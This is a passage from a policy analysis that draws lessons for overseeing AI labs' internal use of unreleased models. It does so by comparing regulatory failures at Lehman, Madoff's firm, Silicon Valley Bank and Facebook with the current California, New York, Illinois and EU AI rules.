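In a Repo 105, the bank hands over $105 million of securities for $100 million of cash and records a sale. Lehman justified calling this a sale by pointing to the extra $5 million of collateral. The bank then shows $100 million of cash and a $5 million claim connected with the securities it will buy back, so its total assets don't change and no new debt appears. It uses the cash to pay off $100 million of other debts.

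| | Reported assets ($ million) | Reported debts ($ million) | Equity ($ million) | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 960 | 40 | 25 |
| After an ordinary repo, with the cash used to pay debts | 1,000 | 960 | 40 | 25 |
| After a Repo 105, with the cash used to pay debts | 900 | 860 | 40 | 22.5 |

The bank still owes the $100 million. A few days into the new quarter, it borrows the money elsewhere to get the securities back, and its leverage returns to 25.

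Lehman did this with $38.6 billion at the end of the last quarter of 2007, $49.1 billion a quarter later and $50.38 billion the quarter after that. Investors and rating agencies had begun pressing investment banks to reduce their leverage in mid-2007, and Lehman could not sell many of its property assets without large losses. Its chief financial officer, Erin Callan, told analysts she was trying to offer "a great amount of transparency on the balance sheet" but did not mention Repo 105. Lehman's board did not know about it. Martin Kelly, who oversaw preparing the accounts, warned two successive finance chiefs that the transactions had no substance and could damage the firm's reputation if they became known.

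Fuld, Lehman's chief executive, later told Congress that newspapers had wrongly accused the firm of hiding toxic assets. He said nearly all the securities were liquid and most were government bonds. But Valukas had accused Lehman of hiding debt, which it could do just as well with government bonds.

Two of the five conditions failed at Lehman. The firm did not disclose its debts accurately, and although it did disclose its risk limits accurately and SEC staff understood the disclosure, nobody penalized it for breaking them. Valukas thought the SEC could have discovered Repo 105 by asking basic questions about off-balance-sheet transactions, which every regulator had reason to ask after Enron's collapse. It is hard to say whether the SEC would have acted on accurate answers, given how it treated the breaches it did know about.

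Cox ended the programme eleven days after the bankruptcy. In the SEC's *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008), he wrote that the crisis had made it "abundantly clear that voluntary regulation does not work", because banks could withdraw at will, which weakened the programme's mandate. A regulator in this position risks losing both its influence and its information if it presses a firm too hard. An agency that relied on AI labs' voluntary reports would run the same risk, and a lab that withdrew might not come under a European supervisor instead.

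### Madoff

The SEC had much clearer powers over Bernard Madoff. He ran a registered brokerage, so officials could inspect its books, question him under oath and ask a court to shut him down. He also managed money for clients and reported steady profits from trading shares and options, but he did almost no trading for them. He was running a Ponzi scheme, paying clients who withdrew money with deposits from others. When he confessed in December 2008, his clients believed they had about $65 billion with him.

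The SEC first came close to uncovering Madoff's fraud in 1992, when it investigated two accountants who were promising investors safe, high returns and had placed all the money with him. It stopped their business but did not establish whether Madoff's trades were real. Harry Markopolos, a derivatives specialist in Boston whose employer had asked him to reproduce Madoff's results, complained to the SEC in 2000, 2001 and 2005. His 2005 complaint, titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", listed about thirty warning signs. One was that Madoff's supposed strategy would have needed more options than existed in the market.

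SEC examiners in Washington and New York looked into Madoff's firm separately, and the New York team learned of the Washington examination from Madoff himself. Both teams concentrated on whether he was trading ahead of his customers' orders, a more familiar kind of abuse. The Washington examiners drafted a letter asking another regulator for independent trading data but did not send it because the data would take too long to review. In 2006 enforcement lawyers questioned Madoff under oath, and he gave them the number of his account at the central depository that should have held his clients' shares. The account held almost nothing, but the lawyers did not ask the depository what was in it.

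In 2009, David Kotz, the SEC's inspector general, investigated the agency's failure to uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme. His central finding, quoted in ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Inspector General Report* (2009), was that the SEC had received "more than ample information" in detailed complaints to justify a thorough examination. He found no evidence that financial or other improper ties to Madoff had influenced the work of examiners or investigators, according to the summary of the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC To Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme*.

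The second condition, that information reach someone who can interpret it, therefore failed even though the SEC had honest staff, good tips and ample legal power. An examiner who did not follow Markopolos's argument about options could still have asked the depository for a statement, but staff mostly checked Madoff's story against documents and answers that he supplied. Their inquiries may even have done harm, because Madoff could tell nervous investors that the SEC had examined him and found no fraud.

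### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) took deposits from technology companies and their investors. Its assets grew from $71 billion to over $211 billion between 2019 and 2021. It put much of the money into bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Most of its deposits were above the government insurance limit, so customers had a strong reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

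The Federal Reserve (2023), SVB's main federal supervisor, published its own review seven weeks after the bank failed in March 2023. It found that standards for the bank had been too low and that supervision "did not work with sufficient force and urgency". Examiners had documented many of the problems. When they find a weakness, they can issue a "matter requiring attention" or, for more serious cases, a "matter requiring immediate attention". They had issued SVB 54 such findings since 2019, and 31 were still open when it failed. Twelve of those required immediate attention. The oldest dated from June 2019. Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight* put the number of open findings at about three times that of similar banks.

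The important delays came after a new team took over in 2021, when SVB had grown large enough for stricter supervision. On 2 November 2021 the team sent the bank six findings about its liquidity, meaning its ability to pay withdrawals. The bank's stress tests used unsuitable assumptions, and its emergency funding plan was unrealistic. The team also considered downgrading the bank's governance rating, but held back because the previous team had rated the bank satisfactory only months before and officials wanted more evidence.

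The governance examination that followed led to three more findings in May 2022, all requiring immediate attention, on the board, the risk-management programme and the internal auditors. The downgrade came on 17 August 2022, nine months after the team first discussed it. Under the Federal Reserve's rules, the lower rating created a presumption that officials would take informal enforcement action, so they began drafting a memorandum of understanding with the bank. Several offices had to agree on the text, and they waited to see whether upcoming examinations would add to it. The memorandum was still a draft when the bank failed, nearly seven months after the downgrade.

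SVB failed its own new stress test. At the end of August 2022, it was about $18 billion short of what it would need to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. In October, its managers changed two of the test's assumptions, which reduced the apparent need by about $8 billion and $5 billion. They also raised some funding, but the new assumptions added none. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* concluded that the bank was apparently breaking a binding liquidity rule and that supervisors should have ordered its board to fix the shortfall immediately. Supervisors knew about the changed assumptions and planned to look at them in their 2023 review.

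Supervisors had spent nine months on a downgrade of the bank, but they had only two days to deal with the run on its deposits. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it was selling securities and planned to raise capital. Depositors withdrew over $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after. California's banking regulator closed the bank on 10 March.

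The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* describe supervisors who were slow to act and also misjudged the bank. They did not fully appreciate how vulnerable it was, and gave its liquidity the top rating every year from 2017 to 2021. When they did find problems, they kept gathering evidence and seeking consensus. Staff told the reviewers that pressure from above to reduce the burden on banks had raised the standard of proof they felt they had to meet. In 2021 they dropped a planned enforcement memorandum on information technology because they thought policymakers would not support it. The fifth condition, timing, failed most clearly, but weak interpretation helped cause the delay.

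A witness before the House Oversight Committee (2023) read the same record differently, arguing that supervisors were assertive enough but spent their effort on internal processes and minor risks. The list of open findings gives that view some support. Six concerned liquidity and one concerned interest-rate risk, the two dangers that brought the bank down, while about a dozen dealt with computer systems, data and who had access to them. The Federal Reserve also had an interest in how its failure was explained. Its *Preface* (2023) acknowledges that staff wrote the review quickly and with hindsight, although none of them had directly supervised the bank. The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General (2023) later confirmed that supervisors had identified weaknesses but did not downgrade the bank until August 2022.

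If the witness is right, faster escalation would have achieved less than the Federal Reserve supposed, because the bank might have spent the extra months fixing its password controls. On either reading, the number of findings is a poor measure of a regulator's performance. An AI agency could likewise send a lab thirty letters about its documentation without ever asking about the purpose of the chief executive's private project.

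### When securities disclosure works

These cases are all failures, chosen because someone investigated them, so they are weak evidence of how often disclosure succeeds. Public companies in the United States must publish accounts that an outside auditor has checked. Shareholders can sue over misleading statements, the SEC can seek penalties and prosecutors can bring criminal charges. If this system restrains managers, investors should value a company more highly once the system applies to it.

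Michael Greenstone, Paul Oyer and Annette Vissing-Jorgensen (2006) tested this in *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments*. Before 1964 the main disclosure rules applied to companies listed on stock exchanges. Congress then extended them to large companies whose shares traded outside the exchanges. The study compared the newly covered companies with listed companies of similar size and value, which the law did not affect. Between the first proposal and the date the law took effect, shares in the most affected companies returned 11.5 to 22.1 per cent more than expected. These shares gained about 3.5 per cent in the weeks around the announcement that the company had begun to comply.

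Share prices measure what investors expected, and nobody observed the managers' conduct directly. The study also could not determine how much of the gain came at the expense of company insiders. But a transfer from insiders to ordinary shareholders would be evidence of restraint, since it would mean insiders expected to take less for themselves. Like the studies of workplace safety and drinking water, this one measured disclosure backed by enforcement.

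Lehman's behaviour is evidence that published accounts can put pressure on managers. Its managers paid extra to disguise $50 billion of debt, which they would not have done if investors had been indifferent to it. Some of them also reduced real risks, though late. SVB's depositors reacted even more forcefully to a public announcement, and the bank failed within two days.

The legal aftermath at Lehman is less encouraging. Valukas found colorable claims, meaning claims with enough evidence to take to court, against Fuld and other senior officers over misleading financial reports, and against the auditor, Ernst & Young, for professional negligence. He found none arising from the decision to buy Archstone or from other investments that broke Lehman's limits, because managers had made them in the hope of profit. Disclosure law provided grounds to sue Lehman's leaders for misdescribing the risks,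 but not for taking them. A reporting law for AI could have the same gap, because a lab that accurately described its chief executive's project would have complied.

### What carries over to AI labs

A bank's internal limits are the clearest parallel to a lab's safety thresholds. Lehman raised its limit after breaking it, and SVB changed its stress test after failing it. Each could then report an improvement. A lab that writes its own thresholds can also redefine them when they get in the way of a valuable project. Reporting the new threshold to an official only records the change unless the official has some power to hold the lab to the old one.

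Of the three cases, Madoff's is the most relevant to deliberate misuse. The managers of Lehman and SVB took too much risk, but they wanted their firms to survive, so heeding a regulator's warning was at least partly in their interest. Madoff wanted only to avoid discovery. Investigators could have checked his claims against the records of exchanges, trading partners and the depository. The nearest equivalent for a lab that rents its computers is the cloud provider, which could confirm how much computing power a project used, but probably not its purpose. A lab that owns its data centres might have no outsider who could confirm even that.

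Financial regulators also had standard accounts, which AI regulators lack. Because accounting rules define assets and debts, Valukas could later calculate Repo 105's effect precisely. No comparable rules define a suspicious project, so the second condition is harder to meet for a lab than for a bank, and the lab has more room to dispute the evidence.

Deposit insurance gives a government a reason to inspect banks and close failing ones, because it has promised to repay depositors. American law even obliges regulators to intervene when a bank's capital falls below set levels. Officials could shut Silicon Valley Bank within a day because they had a legal procedure for doing so. They had also closed many banks before. They had about a century of precedent, along with examination manuals, rating scales and an established order of sanctions, but they were still too slow to act. A new AI agency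 would have to develop these procedures and tools while supervising companies that change their models every few months.

Supervising a lab may be easier than supervising a bank in one respect. A bank supervisor has reason to hesitate because acting openly could start a run. A lab's internal project has no depositors, so suspending it doesn't carry that risk. A two-week suspension would delay the company's work and perhaps reduce its lead, but the lab could resume the project if the suspicion proved unfounded.

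Labs might become more guarded if the agency that receives their reports could also punish them. Cox recalled that the Federal Reserve was reluctant to share supervisory information with the SEC because it feared banks would be less forthcoming if they expected the SEC to use what they said against them. Most of the information lost would be from companies with nothing sinister to hide, whose engineers would start clearing every answer with a lawyer. A chief executive who meant to misuse a model would be unlikely to disclose it whether or not the agency could punish the company.

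## Social media: disclosure, audits and fines

Since 2012 Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021, has faced confidential audits, a record fine, a leak of its own research, jury trials and a European law under which it must publish reports and can be fined. Mark Zuckerberg has run the company throughout and holds a majority of shareholder votes, so neither colleagues nor investors can easily overrule him.

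### What the privacy assessors checked

In 2011 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, accused Facebook of misleading users about how much of their data it shared with other companies' apps. Facebook settled by accepting a consent order, a binding agreement that a company can be fined for breaking. From August 2012 Facebook had to run a privacy programme that dealt with the risks of new and existing products and protected users' information. An independent professional had to assess the programme every two years and report to the FTC. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC, which listed these duties in its 2017 assessment (PwC, 2018). The FTC released that assessment to the public a year later.

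In 2014 about 270,000 people installed a personality quiz that a Cambridge University researcher had built as a Facebook app. At the time, Facebook let such apps also collect data about a user's friends, so the quiz gathered data on as many as 87 million people. The researcher passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a British political consulting firm that later worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The Guardian reported some of this in December 2015. Facebook told the firm to delete the data, accepted the firm's assurance that it had, and did not tell the users.

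PwC's 2017 assessment of Facebook's privacy controls covered the two years to February 2017, a period that included the Guardian's article and Facebook's response. PwC concluded that the controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness". EPIC (2018), a privacy group that had requested the assessment under freedom of information law, pointed out that Cambridge Analytica had taken the data before PwC wrote this.

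PwC had based its opinion on Facebook managers' own description of the privacy programme, in a document called "Management's Assertion". According to Wccftech's *FTC and PwC’s 2017 Privacy Audit of Facebook*, Facebook already knew about the misuse. The professional standards PwC followed also let written policies count as evidence. In MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations*, a congressional aide said that assessors would check whether new employees attended training, but not whether they then followed the rules. A policy forbidding developers to sell users' data could therefore count in Facebook's favour even if developers ignored it.

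David Vladeck, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau when it negotiated the order, told MLex that "we probably would write them differently" now. PwC's next assessment did fault Facebook's privacy controls, The Hill reported in 2019 (*Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*), but by then newspapers had been covering the scandal for a year.

Unlike the SEC, which lacked clear powers over Lehman's parent company, the FTC could have sought penalties from Facebook at any time. But it lacked accurate information, even though it had required regular audits. An AI lab that hired an assessor on the same terms could show the assessor a written rule on who may use an unreleased model, and the assessor could approve the rule without learning that the chief executive's private project was exempt.

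### The $5 billion penalty

In March 2018 newspapers published a former Cambridge Analytica employee's account of what the firm had done, and the FTC opened an investigation. In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about one month of its revenue, to settle charges that it had violated the 2012 order. The FTC (2019) called the sum record-breaking.

The new order corrected several weaknesses of the old one. Assessors had to gather and test their own evidence rather than rely primarily on what managers told them. The FTC could approve or remove the assessor. Zuckerberg had to certify every quarter that the company was complying, and he risked personal penalties for certifying falsely. Facebook also had to tell the FTC within 30 days of discovering that someone had compromised the data of 500 or more users. Under that rule, the FTC would have heard about Cambridge Analytica by early 2016.

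A new board committee with no company officers on it would oversee privacy. According to a summary on the legal website JD Supra, shareholders could remove its members only for cause and by a two-thirds vote. Zuckerberg controlled more than half the votes but less than two thirds, so he could not dismiss them alone. A government worried about an AI lab's chief executive could require the same protection for the lab's safety board, which would address one of the doubts about internal oversight boards.

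The FTC's three Republican commissioners voted for the settlement and its two Democrats voted against it. Commissioner Rohit Chopra (2019) argued in his dissent that the violations followed directly from Facebook's business of tracking people to target ads at them, which the order did not change. He said agencies "cannot claim victory" when companies break the law, pay and still make a profit (Common Dreams, 2019). He also objected that the settlement shielded executives. The Consumer Federation of America (2019) shared this concern because the FTC had given up all consumer protection claims it knew of before 12 June 2019 against the company, its officers and its directors, including claims unrelated to the case.

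Simons, Phillips and Wilson (2019), who formed the FTC majority, wrote in *Statement of Chairman Joe Simons and Commissioners Noah Joshua Phillips* that the settlement with Facebook "far exceeds" what the agency could have expected from years of litigation. They may have been right about what courts would have awarded at the time, but even the largest penalty available can be too small to deter. Facebook's leaders paid nothing themselves, and the settlement reduced their legal risk.

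Facebook's shares rose by 1.8 per cent on 12 July 2019, when the press reported that the commissioners had approved the deal. The rise shows only that the terms were no worse than investors feared, because share prices respond mainly to unexpected news and Facebook had told investors in April to expect a penalty of $3 billion to $5 billion. Critics were wrong to take it as proof that the fine did not hurt the company.

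In May 2023 the FTC said that the new assessor had found gaps and weaknesses in Facebook's privacy programme. The agency proposed to bar Meta from profiting from data on users under 18, and Meta challenged the move in court. Unlike the earlier audits, the stricter one had at least produced a critical report that the agency tried to act on.

### Haugen's documents

The FTC's orders concerned privacy, so they gave assessors no reason to ask what Facebook knew about its effects on teenagers. The public began to learn this in September 2021, when the Wall Street Journal started publishing articles based on internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied before leaving the company. She also gave documents to the SEC and testified before a Senate subcommittee in October.

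A 2019 slide summarised Facebook's research on Instagram with the words "we make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". Other documents described a programme that exempted millions of prominent users from some rules, and staff warnings that a change to the news feed rewarded angry posts. Facebook replied that journalists had misrepresented the research. It said that for most problems in the survey, teenagers struggling with them were more likely to say that Instagram helped than that it hurt. The figures were self-reported, so they could not establish that Instagram caused the harm. But they did show that managers had received a warning that the public had not seen.

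The company responded to the publicity within two weeks by pausing work on a version of Instagram for children under 13. It added reminders to take a break in December and tools for parents in 2022. It also restricted which employees could read internal discussions about platform safety, which made a similar leak less likely. Publicity can thus lead a company to improve its products while also leaving outsiders with less information.

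Congress held hearings, and the Senate approved the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the bill lapsed without a vote in the House of Representatives. Financial Express' *Meta, Google hit with $6M verdict over dangerous designs for kids* reported in March 2026 that Congress had still declined to pass comprehensive legislation, although at least 20 states had enacted laws on children and social media in 2025.

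The documents had more effect through the courts. In November 2021 Ohio's attorney general sued the company on behalf of a state pension fund, alleging that it had misled investors about the harm its products caused. The same month a group of state attorneys general announced an investigation of Instagram, citing the published research. That investigation led to a suit in 2023. The Korea Times' *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports that the suit accused Meta of designing features to addict children and hiding the risks.

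American plaintiffs can compel a company to hand over documents once a suit is under way, so the later cases did not have to rely on what Haugen had copied. The Free Press Journal's *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026) quotes one document that jurors in Los Angeles saw: "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens." It is hard to know how many of these cases would exist without the leak, but the attorneys general said openly that it had prompted theirs.

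### The trials of 2026

On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google's YouTube had designed their platforms negligently, knew the design was dangerous and failed to warn users. It was the first American jury verdict to treat social media apps as defective products. The jury awarded $6 million, of which Meta owed 70 per cent, to a 20-year-old woman who had used the apps since childhood. Her case was the first of more than 1,500 similar ones to reach trial, according to *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial* (Duffy, 2026). Meta appealed in July.

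Juries have decided few of the other cases. The next plaintiff in Los Angeles, a Florida teenager, dropped his case against Meta days before trial (Constantin, 2026, *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case*). Meta settled with two more teenagers in October, one of them after jury selection had begun. Geo News expected that trial to continue against Snap alone (*Meta settles with teen during trial testing claims social media caused depression*, 2026).

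The states' case went to trial in Oakland in August and ended within ten days, before Zuckerberg could testify. Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed with 52 attorneys general, from states, territories and the District of Columbia, to pay up to $17.1 billion and change its apps. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) lists the changes, including a default two-hour daily limit for users under 18 and a block from midnight to 6 a.m. that only a parent can lift. Meta may also no longer make misleading claims about its safety features.

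Only $12 billion of Meta's teen social media settlement is guaranteed, and the rest depends on whether competitors accept similar terms (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). Spread over ten years, $12 billion is about 0.6 per cent of Meta's 2025 revenue each year, so the restrictions on the product may matter more to the company than the payments.

The settlement also brings back an outside auditor, with better access than PwC had. The auditor may examine staff, systems, raw data and internal messages, and can take concerns directly to a committee of attorneys general. Meta must write a plan to correct any material weakness the auditor finds, but it need not follow other recommendations. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit group, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states would apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so parents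 are unlikely to see the data. But the attorneys general can return to court, unlike an official who only receives reports.

New Mexico stayed out of the settlement and won two cases of its own. In March a jury found that Meta had misled users about children's safety and ordered it to pay $375 million. A judge later added $567 million for a teenage mental health fund and ordered changes to the apps. The other case concerned Cambridge Analytica. The FTC had given up its claims in 2019, but the states could still sue, and New Mexico did so in 2021. In September 2026 jurors found more than 43 million violations of the state's consumer protection law, each punishable by up to $5,000. The maximum penalty was about $219 billion, but the judge reduced it to $25 billion on 21 October, according to The Straits Times' *Meta ordered to pay US$25b to New Mexico*. Meta, which had argued for no more than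 $3.4 billion, says it will appeal.

Mint's *43 million ‘willful violations’* reports that the judge also called Facebook's own inquiry into the scandal deliberately ineffective, because senior executives had pressed staff to keep the cost down and were reluctant to set a standard for later investigations. A regulator who asks a company to investigate itself may get a similarly weak investigation.

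*Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (Schuettler, 2026) reports that Meta's shares were trading 2 per cent higher after the announcement. The company was worth $1.8 trillion and due to publish its earnings that afternoon, so the share price is weak evidence of how investors viewed the penalty. They may also expect an appeal court to reduce it. If the penalty stands, Meta will owe a state of about two million people five times what the FTC accepted.

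### Europe joins reports to fines

The European Union's Digital Services Act combines disclosure requirements with penalties. In 2023 it began to apply to the largest online platforms and search engines, those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year, each company must assess the serious risks its service creates, such as harm to children or the spread of illegal content, and take reasonable measures against them. It must also pay an independent auditor to check whether it has met its obligations. If the auditor's opinion is not fully positive, the company has a month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain why it will not. It must publish its risk assessments and audit reports, though it may remove confidential material.

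Researchers provide a check independent of the company's account. They can request data that is public on the platform, and researchers vetted by a national regulator can also request internal data to study risks. The European Commission, which enforces the law against the largest platforms, can demand documents, inspect offices and fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. For Meta, that could exceed €12 billion, according to DPA's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*. The Commission can also drop a case in exchange for binding commitments.

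The European Commission's first fine under the Digital Services Act went to X, formerly Twitter, for three transparency failures. X sold blue ticks that users took as proof of a verified identity, kept an inadequate public library of its advertisements and obstructed researchers' access to public data. Anyone with an account could observe this conduct, but the case took almost two years. The Commission opened it on 18 December 2023, published preliminary findings on 12 July 2024 and fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025.

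The cases against Meta and TikTok have taken longer.

| Company and subject | Opened | Preliminary finding | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: blue ticks, advertisement library, researchers' access | December 2023 | July 2024 | Fined €120 million in December 2025 |
| Meta: tools for reporting content and appealing | April 2024 | October 2025 | Binding commitments on 30 November 2026 |
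| Meta: addictive design | May 2024 | July 2026 | Undecided |
| Meta: scam advertisements | April 2024 | December 2026 | Undecided |
| TikTok: addictive design | February 2024 | February 2026 | Undecided |
| TikTok: minors' account settings | February 2024 | July 2026 | Undecided |
| TikTok: harmful loops in the "For You" feed | February 2024 | November 2026 | Undecided |

A preliminary finding is an accusation that the company can answer. TikTok called the finding on addictive design "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*) and also rejected the one on its feed (Cybernews, *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*). The Commission has moved faster in some cases against other companies. Dawn.fi's *Euroopan komissio julkaisi alustavia havaintoja TikTokin käytännöistä* (2026) mentions fines of hundreds of millions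 of euros for the online shops Temu and AliExpress.

In November, Meta committed to reducing the number of clicks users need to report illegal content from between 11 and 20 to two, a change that is easy to measure. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* reports that the company has four months to comply. The deadline will fall almost three years after the Commission opened the case.

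The scam case is better evidence of the value of annual reports. The Commission alleges that Meta neither analysed the risk of scam advertisements properly nor took effective measures against them. It cites evidence that the risk stayed largely the same across the company's first four annual assessments, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to curb scam ads under digital rules*. If the Commission is right, Meta repeatedly reported on a danger without reducing it, even though the law allowed very large fines. Companies knew from the start how large the fines could be, but the Commission imposed none under the law until December 2025.

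### Failure or slow success

One reading of this history is that disclosure failed. The FTC received clean audits while a consulting firm held millions of people's data, Haugen's documents produced no federal law, and Meta made its largest changes for teenagers only when it faced a jury. James Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, told Bansal and Hendrix that the settlement proves that "the prospect of paying real money works".

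Disclosure may instead have worked slowly, by giving investigators a starting point. Newspaper reports led to the FTC's 2019 penalty and later to New Mexico's $25 billion judgment. Haugen's documents led attorneys general to open an investigation within two months, which ended in a settlement that covers most of the country. This explanation fits the record better, since nobody can sue over conduct they don't know about. But it supports the theory that transparency alone is enough less than it seems to, because attorneys general and courts then had to use their powers to demand documents, order changes and impose penalties. The leaks and news reports also did more to start these cases than the audits that regulators had ordered.

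The settlements cannot undo the harm done during the delay. A girl who was 13 when Facebook's researchers made their slide about body image was about 20 when Meta agreed to the new limits for teenagers. Delay also weakens deterrence. A company that discounts future costs at 10 per cent a year values a $25 billion penalty eight years away at about $11.7 billion today, even before allowing for the chance of winning on appeal. The executive who makes the decision may also have left before the penalty is due.

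A judgment eight years away would not deter lab leaders who expect an unreleased model to protect them from punishment, and it could not undo the harm.

Regulators can sometimes act much faster. In April 2024 TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that gave users points for watching videos. The Commission opened a case on 22 April and announced that it intended to suspend the rewards while it investigated, which the law allows when users could suffer serious damage. TikTok suspended them itself two days later and in August made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU. The Commission had not proved a breach or fined anyone, but TikTok knew that the Commission could order it to suspend the rewards.

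It could move that quickly because the feature was on people's phones. Millions of users can describe what happened to them on a platform, parents can sue, and researchers can count clicks or collect advertisements. An unreleased model has no outside users. If a lab's chief executive used one to break into a competitor's systems, the competitor might notice an intrusion but be unable to tell who was behind it. In an American federal court, the competitor would have to set out a plausible case against the lab before it could compel the lab to hand over its records, and those records might contain the only evidence.

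## What authorities may see and order today

Since January 2026, a California law has entitled officials to some of the information labs have about models they never release. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on 1 January 2027, and the European Commission has been able to fine labs under the EU's AI Act since August 2026. Britain and the White House rely on voluntary arrangements with labs.

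### California

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply to "large frontier developers", those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, reproduces the enacted text.

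SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months, unless the developer chooses another reasonable schedule and tells the office in writing. They are confidential and exempt from public records requests. The developer must publish a report on a model only when it makes that model available to third parties, so the law did not require Anthropic to publish one on Model 2.

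Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The office reviews these reports and may forward them to other state agencies, the governor, legislators or the federal government. But the clause on forwarding covers only incident reports and reports from employees, not the summaries of internal use, which only staff with a specific need to know may read. An official who finds something alarming in a summary might therefore be unsure whether the attorney general may see it.

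The act gives the office no power to demand the tests behind a summary, inspect the model or order the lab to stop using it. Only the attorney general can enforce the reporting rules, by suing for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Violations include missing documents, misleading statements, unreported incidents and breaches of the lab's own framework. Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) called the regime foundational but limited, and questioned whether rules centred on disclosure are adequate for catastrophic risks.

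The revenue test creates an odd exception for a lab that keeps its best model to itself, sells very little and is funded by investors. If its revenue stayed below $500 million, it would owe the state no summaries. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, but the act sets penalties only for large developers.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to a law firm's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act shares California's main definitions, but the text the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January gives officials more information and authority than California's law does. Labs must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive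 these reports. Labs must also submit summaries every quarter unless the office agrees to a different schedule. The office may share the summaries with other agencies and must consider sending them to the attorney general. It can also write rules that require labs to report more.

New York also forbids large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state, including for internal use, unless they have filed a disclosure statement. This requirement is weaker than a licence, since the statement need only list names, addresses, major owners and contacts, and the act gives the office no express power to reject one because a model is dangerous. A lab that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, on top of any other liability. For other violations, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

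Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The law carries the same penalties as New York's. It takes effect in January 2027, but some duties, including the audits, begin only in 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

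The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, printed before final passage, describes the audit in detail. The auditor may have no financial interest in the lab, and the lab may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports on whether the lab has complied with the act, including its duty to send summaries of internal use. The lab then has 30 days to publish the report with redactions. The bill's duty to publish and follow a framework also starts in 2028.

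The Illinois audit is stricter than the one PwC gave Facebook, but the auditor still measures a lab largely against the lab's own framework. If that framework has no rule on what a chief executive may do with an unreleased model, a chief executive's private project cannot breach it, and the auditor has no reason to ask about the project.

None of the three state acts provides for an order to stop using a model. An attorney general might ask a court for one under older laws against unlawful business practices, because all three acts preserve existing remedies. The attorney general would first need evidence that the lab had broken a rule.

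### The European Union

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission stronger powers over general-purpose models. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and other information from a model's provider. If these are not enough to judge compliance, Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model, with access to the source code if necessary. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, one tenth of California's threshold.

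Article 93 lets the Commission require a provider to comply with the act, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

It is disputed whether any of this applies to a model that never leaves the lab. Kwon and Casper, drawing on an analysis by Matteo Pistillo, argue it usually does. The act covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use. It covers general-purpose models only once they are on the market, but under Recital 97, part of the act's explanatory preamble, a model counts as on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Staff who use a model for real work have nearly always connected it to tools and company data, which makes it part of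 such a system. The act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper think the exemption would not cover speeding up commercial product development.

The same recital also supports the opposite view. It exempts a provider's own model when it is used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. It adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, which seems to remove the exemption for the models that matter most here. But recitals only guide a law's interpretation, and a lab could point out that the binding article mentions only placing models on the market.

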